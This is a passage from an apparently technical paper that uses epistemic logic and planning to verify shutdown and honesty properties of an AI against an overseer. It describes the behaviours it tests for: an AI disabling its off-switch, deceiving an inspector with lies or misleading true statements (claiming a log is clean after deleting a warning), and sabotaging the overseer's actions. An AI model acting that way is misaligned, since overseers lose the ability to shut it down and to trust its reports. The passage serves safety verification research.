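For a finite list of single events, one can check these properties mechanically, starting by computing the updated model for each event that can happen in the actual world. P2 requires checking ⟨⟨b⟩⟩F off in each updated model. P3 requires trying each of b's moves, first in the actual world and then in every world that b's arrows reach. P5 requires evaluating the switch rule and carrying out the move it prescribes. One should repeat these steps with the not-m world as the actual world, to count needless shutdowns and to detect an AI that disables the switch while it still has its assigned goal.

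For sequences of events, testing P4 is a planning problem. Maubert and colleagues define the *plan existence problem* as asking whether some sequence of events leads from a given situation to one where a given formula is true. For P4, the formula is m ∧ B_b ¬m and the events are those in the AI's repertoire. If a plan exists, P4 fails, and the plan is a sequence of events that produces the deception. The modeller can use a separate action model for each event or a single one for all of them, since each form can be converted into the other in linear time. The earlier complexity results imply that the search for a plan always terminates for propositional actions but not for all action models.

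In the running example, the search is small enough to do by hand. However long the conversation, the set of worlds a credulous b considers possible is always one of four: both worlds, the m-world alone, the not-m world alone, or none. A skeptic never reaches the empty set, and a reviser has three possible rankings of the worlds, counting the tie. The patterns for long conversations above are so simple because b has so few possible states.

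Once other agents can act, the AI needs a strategy that works whatever the inspector does, not just a plan, and P4 becomes a question about a game. Assigning events to players also gives meaning to the phrase "the AI can bring about". Van Ditmarsch lists the lack of explicit agency as a limitation of his logic, which cannot distinguish a lie by agent a from a private event that nobody caused. He mentions ATL as one of the frameworks that represent agency more explicitly.

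The operator ⟨¡_ab⟩ introduced earlier covers all possible lies from the AI to b. If ⟨¡_ab⟩B_b ¬m is false at the m-world, no believable lie that the AI could put into words would make b believe ¬m. But P4 must also hold for true statements that mislead, such as "the log is clean" after the AI has deleted the warning. These are included if the statement ranges over claims that the AI believes as well as claims it disbelieves. With n belief states, the AI then has at most 2^n − 1 believable statements with different effects, so the search remains finite.

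P2 needs a search over sabotage but not over statements, because the invariance argument covers all statements at once. The search can test whether removing a limited number of actions would make ⟨⟨b⟩⟩F off false. Galimullin and colleagues show that this kind of question is NP-complete for their logic without knowledge. Neither search covers unlisted events, so b should also know which kinds of tampering the repertoire leaves out.
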